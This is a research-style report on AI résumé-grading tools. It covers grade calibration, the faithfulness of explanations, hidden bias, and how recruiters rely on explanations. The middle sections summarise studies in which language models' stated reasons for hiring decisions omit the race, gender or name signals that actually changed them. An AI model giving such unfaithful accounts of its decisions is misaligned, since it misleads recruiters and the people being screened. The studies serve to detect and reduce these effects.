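These figures probably overstate the advantage in an ordinary applicant pool. When the models chose between two summaries, they had no other information, and in the simulation the two versions described the same five people. Real applicants differ in experience and education, so a well-written summary should count for less. Pagan and colleagues found a similar pattern with cover letters. The most favoured AI writer gained 0.45 points out of 10 over the average when evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest advantage was 0.12 when they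 also saw the CV.

A small advantage can move candidates across a cutoff. In the worst combination of writing models, the mismatch pushed 1.8 of 25 better-matched candidates out of the top half, in addition to the two who would have lost their places anyway. Candidates whose letters came from small free models that run on a laptop did worst. The study had no human-written letters, so it compares AI tools only with one another.

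It also lends some support to Talenteria's explanation. Of the 19 features of writing that Pagan and colleagues measured in the letter-only test, similarity to the job advertisement raised scores the most by a wide margin. Models may therefore give higher scores to text that echoes the advertisement, and some may also give higher scores to text that resembles their own.

Xu and colleagues reduced the second effect with fairly simple changes. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text lowered its bias from 82% to 61%. Combining its vote with those of two much smaller models lowered the bias to 30%. The researchers did not test whether the three-model panel chose better candidates, which an employer would want to know before using a system in which two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

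### What success rate does an A imply?

A letter grade doesn't specify a success rate, so someone has to state one before anyone can check the grade's calibration, that is, whether people with that grade succeed at the stated rate. For example, if a vendor stated a success rate for each grade, an employer could check those rates by hiring 50 people with each grade and reviewing their work after a year.

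| Grade | Success rate the vendor states | Successful hires | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| B | 60% | 29 of 50 | 58% |
| C | 40% | 24 of 50 | 48% |
| D | 20% | 15 of 50 | 30% |

The grades are in the right order but badly calibrated. Hires graded A succeed less often than the vendor predicted, and hires graded D succeed more often. The average across all four grades doesn't show these errors, because the vendor predicted a 50% success rate and the employer got 49%. An employer who relied on the predicted rates would work hard to hire an A candidate over a B candidate, expecting a success rate 20 percentage points higher when the actual difference is two points.

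Even those two points may be due to chance. With only 50 hires, the true success rate for A candidates could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. A small employer might need many years to make enough hires to distinguish an A from a B. Vendors are much better placed to do this because they can combine data from many customers.

None of the seven vendors' guides, including Workday's and Dayforce's, gives success rates by grade. Showing a margin of error beside the letter would be a smaller change than adding those rates, but it would help only if recruiters used it well. Whether they would is a question for experiments on showing people a model's confidence.

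### Why interview rates are weak evidence

Workday's claim that top-graded candidates are the most likely to reach an interview would be true even if the software assigned letters at random.

A hypothetical job has 250 applicants, of whom 60 get an A by lottery. One in five applicants is good enough to interview, whatever their letter. The recruiter has 12 interview slots, starts with the As as the software suggests, and stops reading after filling the slots with the 12 suitable people among those 60. The interview rate is 20% for A candidates and zero for everyone else. The recruiter never opened the other 190 applications, about 38 of which came from suitable people.

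*How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that scoring and ranking tend to come early in hiring, before candidates have any direct contact with a person. This timing makes the information a letter grade leaves out a practical concern.

An employer can get better evidence by having recruiters read a random sample of applications with the grades hidden. If the recruiters would interview 30% of the applicants graded A and 10% of those graded C, the grades agree with their judgement. This would not show whether the recruiters are good at spotting people who will do the job well.

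To find out whether grades predict job performance, an employer needs performance data, which it has only for people it hired. If nearly all of them had As, it learns little about how candidates graded C or D would have done. It would have to hire some low-graded candidates on other evidence, such as a work test, and later compare their performance with that of the A candidates.

### Do the requirements predict job performance?

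A score is valid if it predicts what the employer cares about, but some researchers use "validity" for an easier test. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, checked whether language models could choose the résumé that described the more qualified candidate. Many could not consistently, and when two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose. A tool that fails this test is unlikely to predict performance, but one that passes may not predict it either if the qualifications themselves don't matter to the job.

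The standard measure of how well hiring information predicts later job performance is the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known recent summary of these correlations. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, ranked highest, at 0.42. Years of job experience ranked near the bottom, at 0.07.

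If someone picks two employees at random and guesses that the one who did better on the selection measure is also the better performer, a correlation of 0.42 makes the guess right about 64% of the time, and a correlation of 0.07 makes it right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. These percentages assume that both the selection measure and the performance measure follow a normal distribution.

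Other estimates for résumé information are similarly low. *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of about 0.06 between earlier experience and performance in the new job. Lucy Standing, a chartered psychologist, gives the same number for CV screening as a whole in City AM's *Should AI be used to make hiring decisions?*, but she names no study, so her number may be the one for experience alone. An older review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), gave 0.10 for years of education.

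Researchers can measure job performance only among people who were hired. If an employer hires only people with at least five years' experience, everyone in the data is experienced, and experience will seem to matter less than it does among applicants. Statisticians therefore often adjust the correlation between a hiring criterion and job performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much, and lowered the estimate for cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that this approach leaves some estimates too low, and Sackett's team defended it in a reply the same year.

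The dispute matters a lot for cognitive tests but less for years of experience. If 0.07 were doubled to 0.14, the guess between two employees would be right about 54% of the time.

These studies do not show that job requirements are useless. Most of the studies measure experience in years, while a match score can also reflect how relevant the experience was, which may predict performance better. Some requirements are conditions for doing the work at all. A hospital cannot employ an unlicensed nurse, however well that person might perform, and a correlation among licensed nurses does not measure the value of the licence. The evidence gives much less support for ranking candidates by years of experience, so that ten years beats seven.

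Reliability and validity are also linked, because random error weakens any correlation. Suppose true scores among applicants have a standard deviation of 10 and the error is 4, as in the earlier example. That error would lower a match score's correlation with performance from 0.30 to about 0.28. The loss is small across the whole applicant pool, even though the same error gives the candidate at 79 an undeserved A four times in ten. More consistent scoring would help that candidate's rivals, but it would do little for an employer whose job description lists the wrong requirements.

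## Does a list of met and unmet requirements explain the grade?

HiredScore summarizes requirements on a screen called Fit & Gap, which recruiters open from a candidate's profile. It is available only to employers that switch to the August 2026 grading method. According to Workday, the screen marks each basic and preferred qualification as met or not met and shows how the results influenced the grade. Each verdict comes with a written explanation and pointers to the relevant parts of the candidate's parsed profile, such as work experience, education or certifications.

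Workday promises that this screen will lead to "clearer, more trustworthy grading decisions" and less manual work for recruiters. Its announcement includes no test of whether the written explanations match what produced the grade.

Suppose a city transit agency advertises for a bus maintenance supervisor and names five basic qualifications. A candidate called Ortiz applies and gets a C. The wording below is invented, but the list has the parts Workday describes.

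| Basic qualification | Verdict | Written reason | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years repairing diesel engines | Met | Nine years as a diesel mechanic | Work experience |
| Two years supervising mechanics | Met | Shift lead, 2021–2023 | Work experience |
| Commercial driving licence | Met | Licence listed | Certifications |
| High-school diploma | Met | Diploma listed | Education |
| Brake inspection certificate | Not met | No certificate found | None |

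A recruiter who reads this will probably conclude that Ortiz got a C because of the missing brake certificate. Whether that is right depends on how the software calculated the grade from the application.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that a reader finds it reasonable, without being faithful to what produced the grade. The missing certificate is a plausible reason for Ortiz's C because a maintenance supervisor may have to sign off on brake inspections. It would be just as plausible if the software had lowered the grade for another reason.

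*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence. One way to test for either is to change one detail of the input and see whether the answer changes. If Ortiz would still get a C with the certificate, the explanation is unsound, and if a different first name would have produced a B, it is incomplete.

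Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment by Matton and colleagues (2025). GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had to choose the better-qualified nurse from two short descriptions. One candidate was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

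The explanations usually cited the candidates' traits and skills as reasons, and often their age, but never their gender. According to one, the younger candidate won because only her description mentioned problem-solving. After the swap, the explanation was that the older candidate won because of her life and work experience. Anyone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

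### Checklist grading and whole-résumé grading

Software can produce a grade and a list of requirements in two ways. In checklist grading, it judges each requirement separately, then uses a fixed rule to combine the results into a letter. The list therefore shows the actual inputs to the grade. If one missed basic qualification always means a C or D, the recruiter can work out that Ortiz would get an A or B with the certificate.

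In whole-résumé grading, a language model judges the whole application and gives a rationale. Lever describes Talent Fit this way. If such a tool labelled Ortiz "no fit" and its rationale cited the missing brake certificate, the recruiter could not tell from the screen whether adding the certificate would change the label, because no rule connects the label to the rationale.

HiredScore's new method is closer to checklist grading, at least when it places a candidate in the upper or lower half of the scale. But a list of met and unmet requirements may not show the "scores" that help separate a C from a D. Workday also describes assigning the final grade as part of the language-model approach, but doesn't say whether a fixed formula is used. The list is therefore better at explaining why Ortiz did not get a B than why Ortiz got a C instead of a D.

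Even with a pure checklist, the reason written beside a verdict may not be what led the language model to that verdict. The model judges whether a requirement is met and also writes the explanation. Suppose it tends to accept "shift lead" as supervisory experience when the employer is a large transit agency, but not when it is a small garage. An applicant from a small garage might then read that a shift lead "does not supervise staff". The rule would still combine the listed verdicts as designed, but the list would not show that the employer's size had affected this one.

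Luo and colleagues also point out that, when tasks in general are split, each sub-question can still depend on factors that the explanation omits. Splitting does seem to make the reasoning more faithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), answering each sub-question separately produced the most faithful reasoning of the methods compared, but also the least accurate answers. The study tested one model on four question-answering tasks, so the result may not apply to résumés, but it casts some doubt on Workday's expectation that judging requirements one by one will improve accuracy.

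Checklist grading also limits how a hidden bias can affect the grade. A bias towards large employers can lower the grade only by changing the verdict on a requirement, and the recruiter can see and dispute that verdict. In whole-résumé grading, the same bias could lower the grade even if every sentence of the rationale were true.

### Do models state what changed their hiring decisions?

Researchers test whether the listed reasons explain a decision by changing one detail of an application, running the model again, and reading the reasons it gives for both decisions. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step reasoning.

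In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models for racial and gender bias in hiring. They took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Models then decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, and in simple prompts this left little or no difference between the groups.

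The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company description and required a yes or no answer. Asking the models to reason first removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also included the instruction to accept only the top 10%.

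Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode, in a set-up where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing only the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model did not mention the signal in any of those cases.

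These prompts typically had no detailed job description, so the models could rely more on general impressions than a tool that checks five named requirements. Removing names, as Lever and Dayforce do, would block the most obvious signal but not all the others. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, several models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or region.

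*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for hidden influences without choosing them in advance. A language model read a sample of applications and proposed details that might affect a decision. Software then produced two versions of each application, one that emphasized the detail and one that left it out, and compared the decisions. An influence counted as unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

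Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 software engineering job applications. Five models favored women and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, without mentioning these preferences. QwQ-32B also accepted candidates about 4 points more often when the résumé mentioned Spanish, though the job description included no language preference. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because their strict statistical tests would miss smaller effects.

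Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its initial responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. A mention doesn't prove that the detail affected the decision. In a parallel test on loans, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The software that checked whether a model had cited a detail as a reason also made mistakes, agreeing with human readers 84% of the time.

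A model's stated reasons can also affect its decision without fully explaining it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, eight of Karvonen and Marks's prompts on which its decisions varied between attempts. They generated 500 responses for each résumé under each of four names, then restarted the model from each sentence to measure how that sentence changed the chance of an interview. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely.

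But the candidate's name affected which reasons came up. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men, although the correlation was modest at 0.25. Macar and colleagues estimated that, on average, 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision came from changes in which sentences appeared. That percentage is not very reliable, since it comes from one small model and eight résumés, but the mechanism matters for anyone reading a rationale. "Overqualified" may describe a candidate accurately, and it may have lowered the score, yet the model might not have raised it about someone with a different name. Checklist grading leaves less room for this because it judges every candidate on the same requirements.

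None of these experiments tested a vendor's product. Their results apply most directly to grading a résumé as a whole, because the models made one overall decision and explained it.

One possible remedy is to remove the details that the explanation did not cite as reasons, then ask the model again. Luo and colleagues tested this on factual questions accompanied by a misleading hint, using a second model to delete the details. The correlation between how much a detail influenced the answer and how often the explanation cited it rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9. Telling the models to ignore the hint raised it only to between 0.5 and 0.6. A vendor could try something similar by giving the model only the certifications section when it checks for the brake certificate, but the model would then miss a certificate mentioned under work experience.

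### Evidence from groups of candidates

A single candidate's list cannot reveal a bias like those above, because it shows only how the software treated one version of one application. Detecting a pattern requires comparing many candidates. Workday commissioned the consultancy Secretariat to do this with grades from Workday's own hiring between September 2025 and February 2026. The data covered US residents who applied for jobs in the New York City area, in the five job profiles with the most applications. Secretariat found no evidence of disparate impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for one demographic group.

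The analysis predates the August 2026 grading method, and Workday warns that results may differ at other employers. Such audits can also miss effects of the size that Arcuschin and colleagues found. These audits usually divide one group's success rate by another's, and Lever says US regulators use a threshold of 0.8. If 50% of women and 46% of men got an A or B, the ratio would be 0.92, which would pass both that threshold and Lever's stricter standard of 0.9, even if the names caused the whole gap.

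### What a recruiter can check

The strongest argument for a requirement summary is that recruiters can check its claims against the résumé. A recruiter who sees only a C can disagree with it but has nothing to look up. If the summary includes "No brake certificate found" and the certificate is on page two of the résumé, the recruiter can catch the mistake, even if something other than the certificate lowered the grade.

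HiredScore's pointer leads to the parsed profile, the software's rearranged version of the résumé, so the recruiter may have to look further. If the parser skipped a footer containing Ortiz's certificate, the parsed profile will also lack the certificate and will agree with the list of requirements. Workday's *Concept: Candidate Profiles* describes a separate Attachments tab where recruiters can download the original file or search it for a word such as "brake". Another tab holds the candidate's answers to screening questions, which may also mention the certificate.

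Dates need the same care because "Shift lead, 2021–2023" could mean anything from just over a year (December 2021 to January 2023) to three years (January 2021 to December 2023). The software marked the two-year requirement as met, but the résumé doesn't show whether Ortiz worked that long, so the recruiter would have to ask. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* says overrides are for errors of this sort, where a manual review finds missing or misinterpreted information. It also advises employers to decide what recruiters must document when they override a score.

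A single "not met" on an otherwise complete list is especially worth checking. In the earlier checklist example, each of five requirements is judged correctly 95% of the time. About 20% of applicants who meet all five would get exactly one false "not met" (5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴), and about 78% of those who truly miss one would get a list with a single "not met". If these two groups are the same size and other applicants are left aside, roughly one in five lists like Ortiz's would belong to someone who meets every requirement.

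Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. Roy and colleagues also had the four models mark qualifications in the altered résumés as present, absent or unclear. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected 87% of the missing requirements. MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%, so its lists would often credit candidates with qualifications that their résumés no longer documented. All four models reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added.

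Models also sometimes say information is missing when it is present. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer quiz questions by choosing between short profiles of films or people, then say what a rejected option lacked. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact that was in the profile.

Rastogi also tested accurate complaints by adding the missing fact to the rejected profile and asking again. As a control, Rastogi separately added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. In 25 of about 380 questions put to three models, the model switched to the rejected profile only when the missing fact was added. In 7, it switched only when the irrelevant sentence was added. The stated reason seems to have mattered in some cases, but for most questions, adding the fact made no more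 difference than adding the irrelevant sentence. A second set of three models showed no clear effect.

Quiz options differ from job applicants, and an option may be the wrong answer even with the missing fact added. But an employer could run the same test on its own software with an invented application. It would submit Ortiz's résumé unchanged, with a brake certificate added, and with an unrelated certificate added, repeating each version several times because scores can vary between runs. If the grade rose only with the brake certificate, the employer would have some evidence that the explanation was sound.

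### What the list cannot show

Even an accurate list would not show whether the agency needs the certificate. If a new supervisor could earn one in the first week, the agency may have been wrong to list it as a basic qualification. The recruiter has to ask the workshop manager, because the résumé doesn't show this either.

Unlike a Greenhouse user, the recruiter also cannot see how much each requirement counted toward the grade. Ortiz's nine years as a mechanic, four more than the agency asked for, may have raised the grade or made no difference.

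The list also omits relevant experience that the job description doesn't ask for. Suppose Ortiz helped another city switch its workshop from diesel to electric buses, and this agency plans to do the same next year. The list would not show that experience, because the job description does not mention electric buses. The engineer in Workday's example would have a similar problem, because a list could correctly mark eight years of experience as "not met" without showing how relevant it was.

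A wrong "not met" can also take more work to find than a wrong "met". The recruiter can check a "met" by following the pointer and reading one passage, but a "not met" has no passage to point to, so they may have to read the whole original résumé. These checks matter most for candidates such as Ortiz, because a recruiter who filters for As and Bs will never open their profiles.

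## Do explanations make recruiters use scores better?

An explanation improves a recruiter's use of a match score if the recruiter follows the score more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Measuring it is a stricter test than asking recruiters whether an explanation helps them or counting how often they agree with the software.

Suppose a tool recommends "interview" or "reject" for each of 100 applicants, and 70 of its recommendations are correct. The invented figures below show how a recruiter might respond to three displays.

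| | Recommendation alone | With a persuasive explanation | With a useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's trust rating (out of 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Follows the tool when it is right | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Follows the tool when it is wrong | 15 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Agreement with the tool | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Correct decisions | 71% | 71% | 85% |

With the persuasive explanation, the recruiter accepts seven more correct recommendations and seven more wrong ones, so trust and agreement rise but the decisions get no better. The recruiter makes 14 more correct decisions with the useful explanation, but agreement stays at 71%, so a vendor that measured only agreement would choose the persuasive one.

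Accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise when recruiters simply follow a good tool more often. If the tool were right 95% of the time, a recruiter who followed 80% of its recommendations at random would make 77 correct decisions in 100. Following 90% at random would raise that to 86, although the recruiter would be no better at spotting errors. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found signs of this in an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy, but people accepted more of both the AI's right answers and its wrong ones.

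### When the recruiter knows something the software doesn't

Recruiters often have information that the software lacks, such as how a phone call with the candidate went. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading an AI's reasoning. Its 752 participants, recruited online, acted as hiring managers, and about 61% said they had some hiring experience.

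Each invented candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined whether hiring the candidate was correct. One extra point for personality fit multiplied the odds that hiring was correct by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education. Participants did not see the formula and had to infer the employer's preferences from ten past decisions. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the same ten decisions but did not have the personality scores.

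In the first 20 rounds, participants also saw only education and experience. In the next 20, they saw those plus a personality fit score, which stood for what a manager might learn by meeting someone. The researchers told them the AI did not have this score. In every round, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback between rounds.

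The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three displays. The first group saw the recommendation after an animation with the words "AI is thinking". The second group also read one paragraph of reasoning, and the third read three arguments for the recommendation. In one example, the second group read that the employer had rejected someone with the same experience as the candidate and much better education. The third group read this argument and two others against hiring the candidate.

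| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when participants also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Improvement in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Once they had extra knowledge, participants in all three groups agreed with the AI less often and made more accurate decisions. But those who read the reasoning still agreed with the AI about four points more often than those who did not, and they gained less from that knowledge. Extensive reasoning had no more effect on agreement than brief reasoning.

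Part of the three-point difference in improvement may be because participants who read the reasoning had less room to improve. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved decisions when participants and the AI had the same information. Accuracy in the later rounds therefore wasn't necessarily three points lower.

The researchers measured how often people's final decisions matched the AI's, which is evidence about reliance, although the title refers to trust. They assigned the displays at random, so they can attribute the difference to the reasoning.

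Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for recruiters. The researchers produced the extensive version by asking the model for three reasons that supported its decision. A requirement summary usually shows points for and against a candidate, so it may be less persuasive. The formula also made personality fit the best guide to a correct decision. A real recruiter's impression from a phone call may be much less informative, and if so, following the software more closely could improve the result.

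### When an explanation reveals possible bias

An explanation might also help people notice that a recommendation is unfair. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Software that searches for candidates online has to make similar judgements when a profile does not state an occupation clearly.

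All participants saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on words relevant to the occupation, such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as pronouns and "husband". The researchers built two simple models that made the same recommendations from different words, so each set of highlights showed words that its model had actually used.

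The AI was right about eight of the 14 people. Its six errors all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%. Participants averaged 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with the job-related highlights and 58.0% with the gendered ones. These differences were not statistically significant.

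Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, against 3.5 for those who saw job-related words highlighted. They also overrode its recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often, according to Gallaga in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, but they were no better at choosing which ones to override. For example, they became more likely to reject the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was one.

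These overrides still made error rates more equal between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers, but 22% of the male ones. The gendered highlights halved that gap of about 19 percentage points, because participants made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men. An employer may value the more equal result, but it didn't come from better detection of the AI's errors.

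The job-related highlights widened the gap, even though the recommendations were the same. This result is more worrying for hiring because recruiters are more likely to see this kind of explanation. When Karvonen and Marks tested language models on résumés, race and gender never appeared in the models' stated reasons, even when they had changed the decision.

Schoeffer and colleagues tested members of the public, not recruiters, and avoided biographies that were easy for the AI to classify. Other kinds of explanation may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports fairer decisions in a study of parole.

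### Do confidence scores work better than explanations?

A tool could show a confidence level for a grade instead of explaining it. Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches in 2020 by asking people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight details from US census records, such as age and occupation. They made a guess, saw information from the AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's.

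In the first experiment, some of the 72 participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. When this figure was above eight, they switched to the AI's answer more often than the other participants, who switched at about the same rate whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

Even so, the confidence scores did not make the final answers more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the participants, working alone, were right 65% of the time. People also tended to do worse on the same cases as the AI. Knowing that an AI is right just 55% of the time on a certain kind of case helps only if the person can do better.

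A second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart showing how each detail raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The chart had no clear effect on when people switched or on their accuracy. Only nine people saw it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Some participants in the first experiment also knew the person's marital status, which the AI lacked. Unlike the extra knowledge in Chen and colleagues' experiment, this made no difference to how often people followed the AI. It was also less useful, since adding marital status raised the AI's accuracy in testing only from 83% to 84%.

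Later research has also mostly found that explanations don't help. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which suggests that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants the AI's answer first and then the explanation, to separate the effects of the two. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading the explanation. The explanation still made them more confident.

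The researchers had told these participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done far better by just accepting its answers. Judging from the published statistics, the sample was only about 27 people, but the result is similar to the one for the persuasive explanation in the table above, where people felt more confident but did not make better decisions.

These results suggest that recruiters might well pay attention to a letter grade given as "B, but could be an A". The added uncertainty would improve decisions only if recruiters had other useful information about the candidates whose grades were uncertain, for example from a screening call.

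### Written reasons in a real competition

Most of these experiments used tasks the researchers had designed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied people screening real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. This task resembles early résumé screening, because evaluators read many applications and pass or fail each one against set criteria.

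In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the rest were community screeners. Some evaluators worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, either alone or with a written rationale.

Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They screened better than people working alone, whether or not the recommendation came with a rationale. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the recommendation more often, but it didn't improve their decisions further. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

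A later version of the research is less favourable to written explanations. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that only recommendations without explanations improved decisions, and that evaluators who read an explanation were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

The effect may depend on which criteria the reasons address. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), distinguished objective criteria, which evaluators can measure, from subjective ones, which require personal judgement. The rationale made no significant difference on the objective criteria. Many lines in a requirement summary, such as a degree or a driving licence, are objective in this sense. A written reason beside "good communication skills" may be more persuasive, but is also harder to check.

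### What do recruiters want, and what do they understand?

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested explanations on 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated part of a commercial résumé-screening product that shows a letter grade beside a "skill match". The original screen is confusing because the top-ranked candidate has an A but a much lower skill match than some candidates ranked lower.

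Each manager first assessed the plain screen, then a version with one of three kinds of explanation: a list of important features, a "what if" statement about what would have changed the result, or a summary of the ranking criteria. The managers rated how trustworthy, clear and useful each screen was. They also judged whether five statements about it were true, such as "the person in second place had more suitable skills", and could answer that the screen did not show this.

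All three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Understanding mostly stayed the same or got worse:

| Explanation added | Change in correct answers, out of five |
|---|---|
| Important features | Rose from 1.98 to 3.35 among managers who rated their AI knowledge as high; no clear change for others |
| "What if" statement | Fell from 2.93 to 2.36 among managers who rated their AI knowledge as low; no clear change for others |
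| Ranking criteria | Fell by about half an answer at every level of AI knowledge |

The one large improvement may be partly due to chance, because those managers had started with unusually low scores. Managers with the same self-rated knowledge in the other groups averaged 2.29 and 2.48 on the plain screen. Tiredness could explain some of the declines, because everyone saw the plain screen first.

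Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed six people, including two recruiters, for *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*. The recruiters liked fuller written explanations because these gave them points to raise when persuading a candidate and an employer that they suited each other. That use is sensible, but it has little to do with finding errors in the match.

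*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) describes a further experiment with 30 people, ten of them recruiters. Participants chose the best match from a list twice, once with real explanations from the software and once with random ones. Their opinion of the system barely changed, and they chose correctly somewhat more often with the random explanations. Schellingerhout concludes that they mostly ignored the explanations and used their own reasoning. They could also easily miss the difference between "somewhat" and "strongly" in the text.

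Several participants were confused when an explanation mentioned something that was not in the CV or the vacancy. They wanted a direct link between each claim and the document. Hireology provides this with quotations that link to the résumé. HiredScore's pointers are less direct because they lead to the parsed profile.

No published experiment appears to have shown some recruiters a letter grade and others a requirement summary for the same candidates. There is little research of any kind on professionals using these tools. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) note in *Resume-ing Control* that little is known about how much control people feel they have when making high-stakes decisions with generative AI.

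Kalff and Simbeck's study is the most relevant because it had HR managers use a screen with a letter grade. It suggests that adding an explanation may make HR managers like a graded screen more without helping them understand it better. The managers made no interview decisions, so the study can't show whether a list of requirements leads to better ones than a letter grade does.

A direct test would randomly give recruiters a letter, a list, both or neither, and include some applications that the software had graded wrongly. It would need to be fairly large. If recruiters accepted 50% of the wrong grades when they saw only a letter, and a list reduced this to 40%, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 400 decisions about wrongly graded applicants in each group. If each recruiter saw five such applicants, that would mean almost 80 recruiters per group, or more if some recruiters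 were consistently more careful than others.

### Why do some explanations help?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes errors much easier to find.

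They tested this by asking people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error.

The highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It did in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, because finding the way out alone took much more effort than following the line. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than the bare suggestion. Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, although only 15 people saw that version. In a separate experiment with bonuses, participants relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

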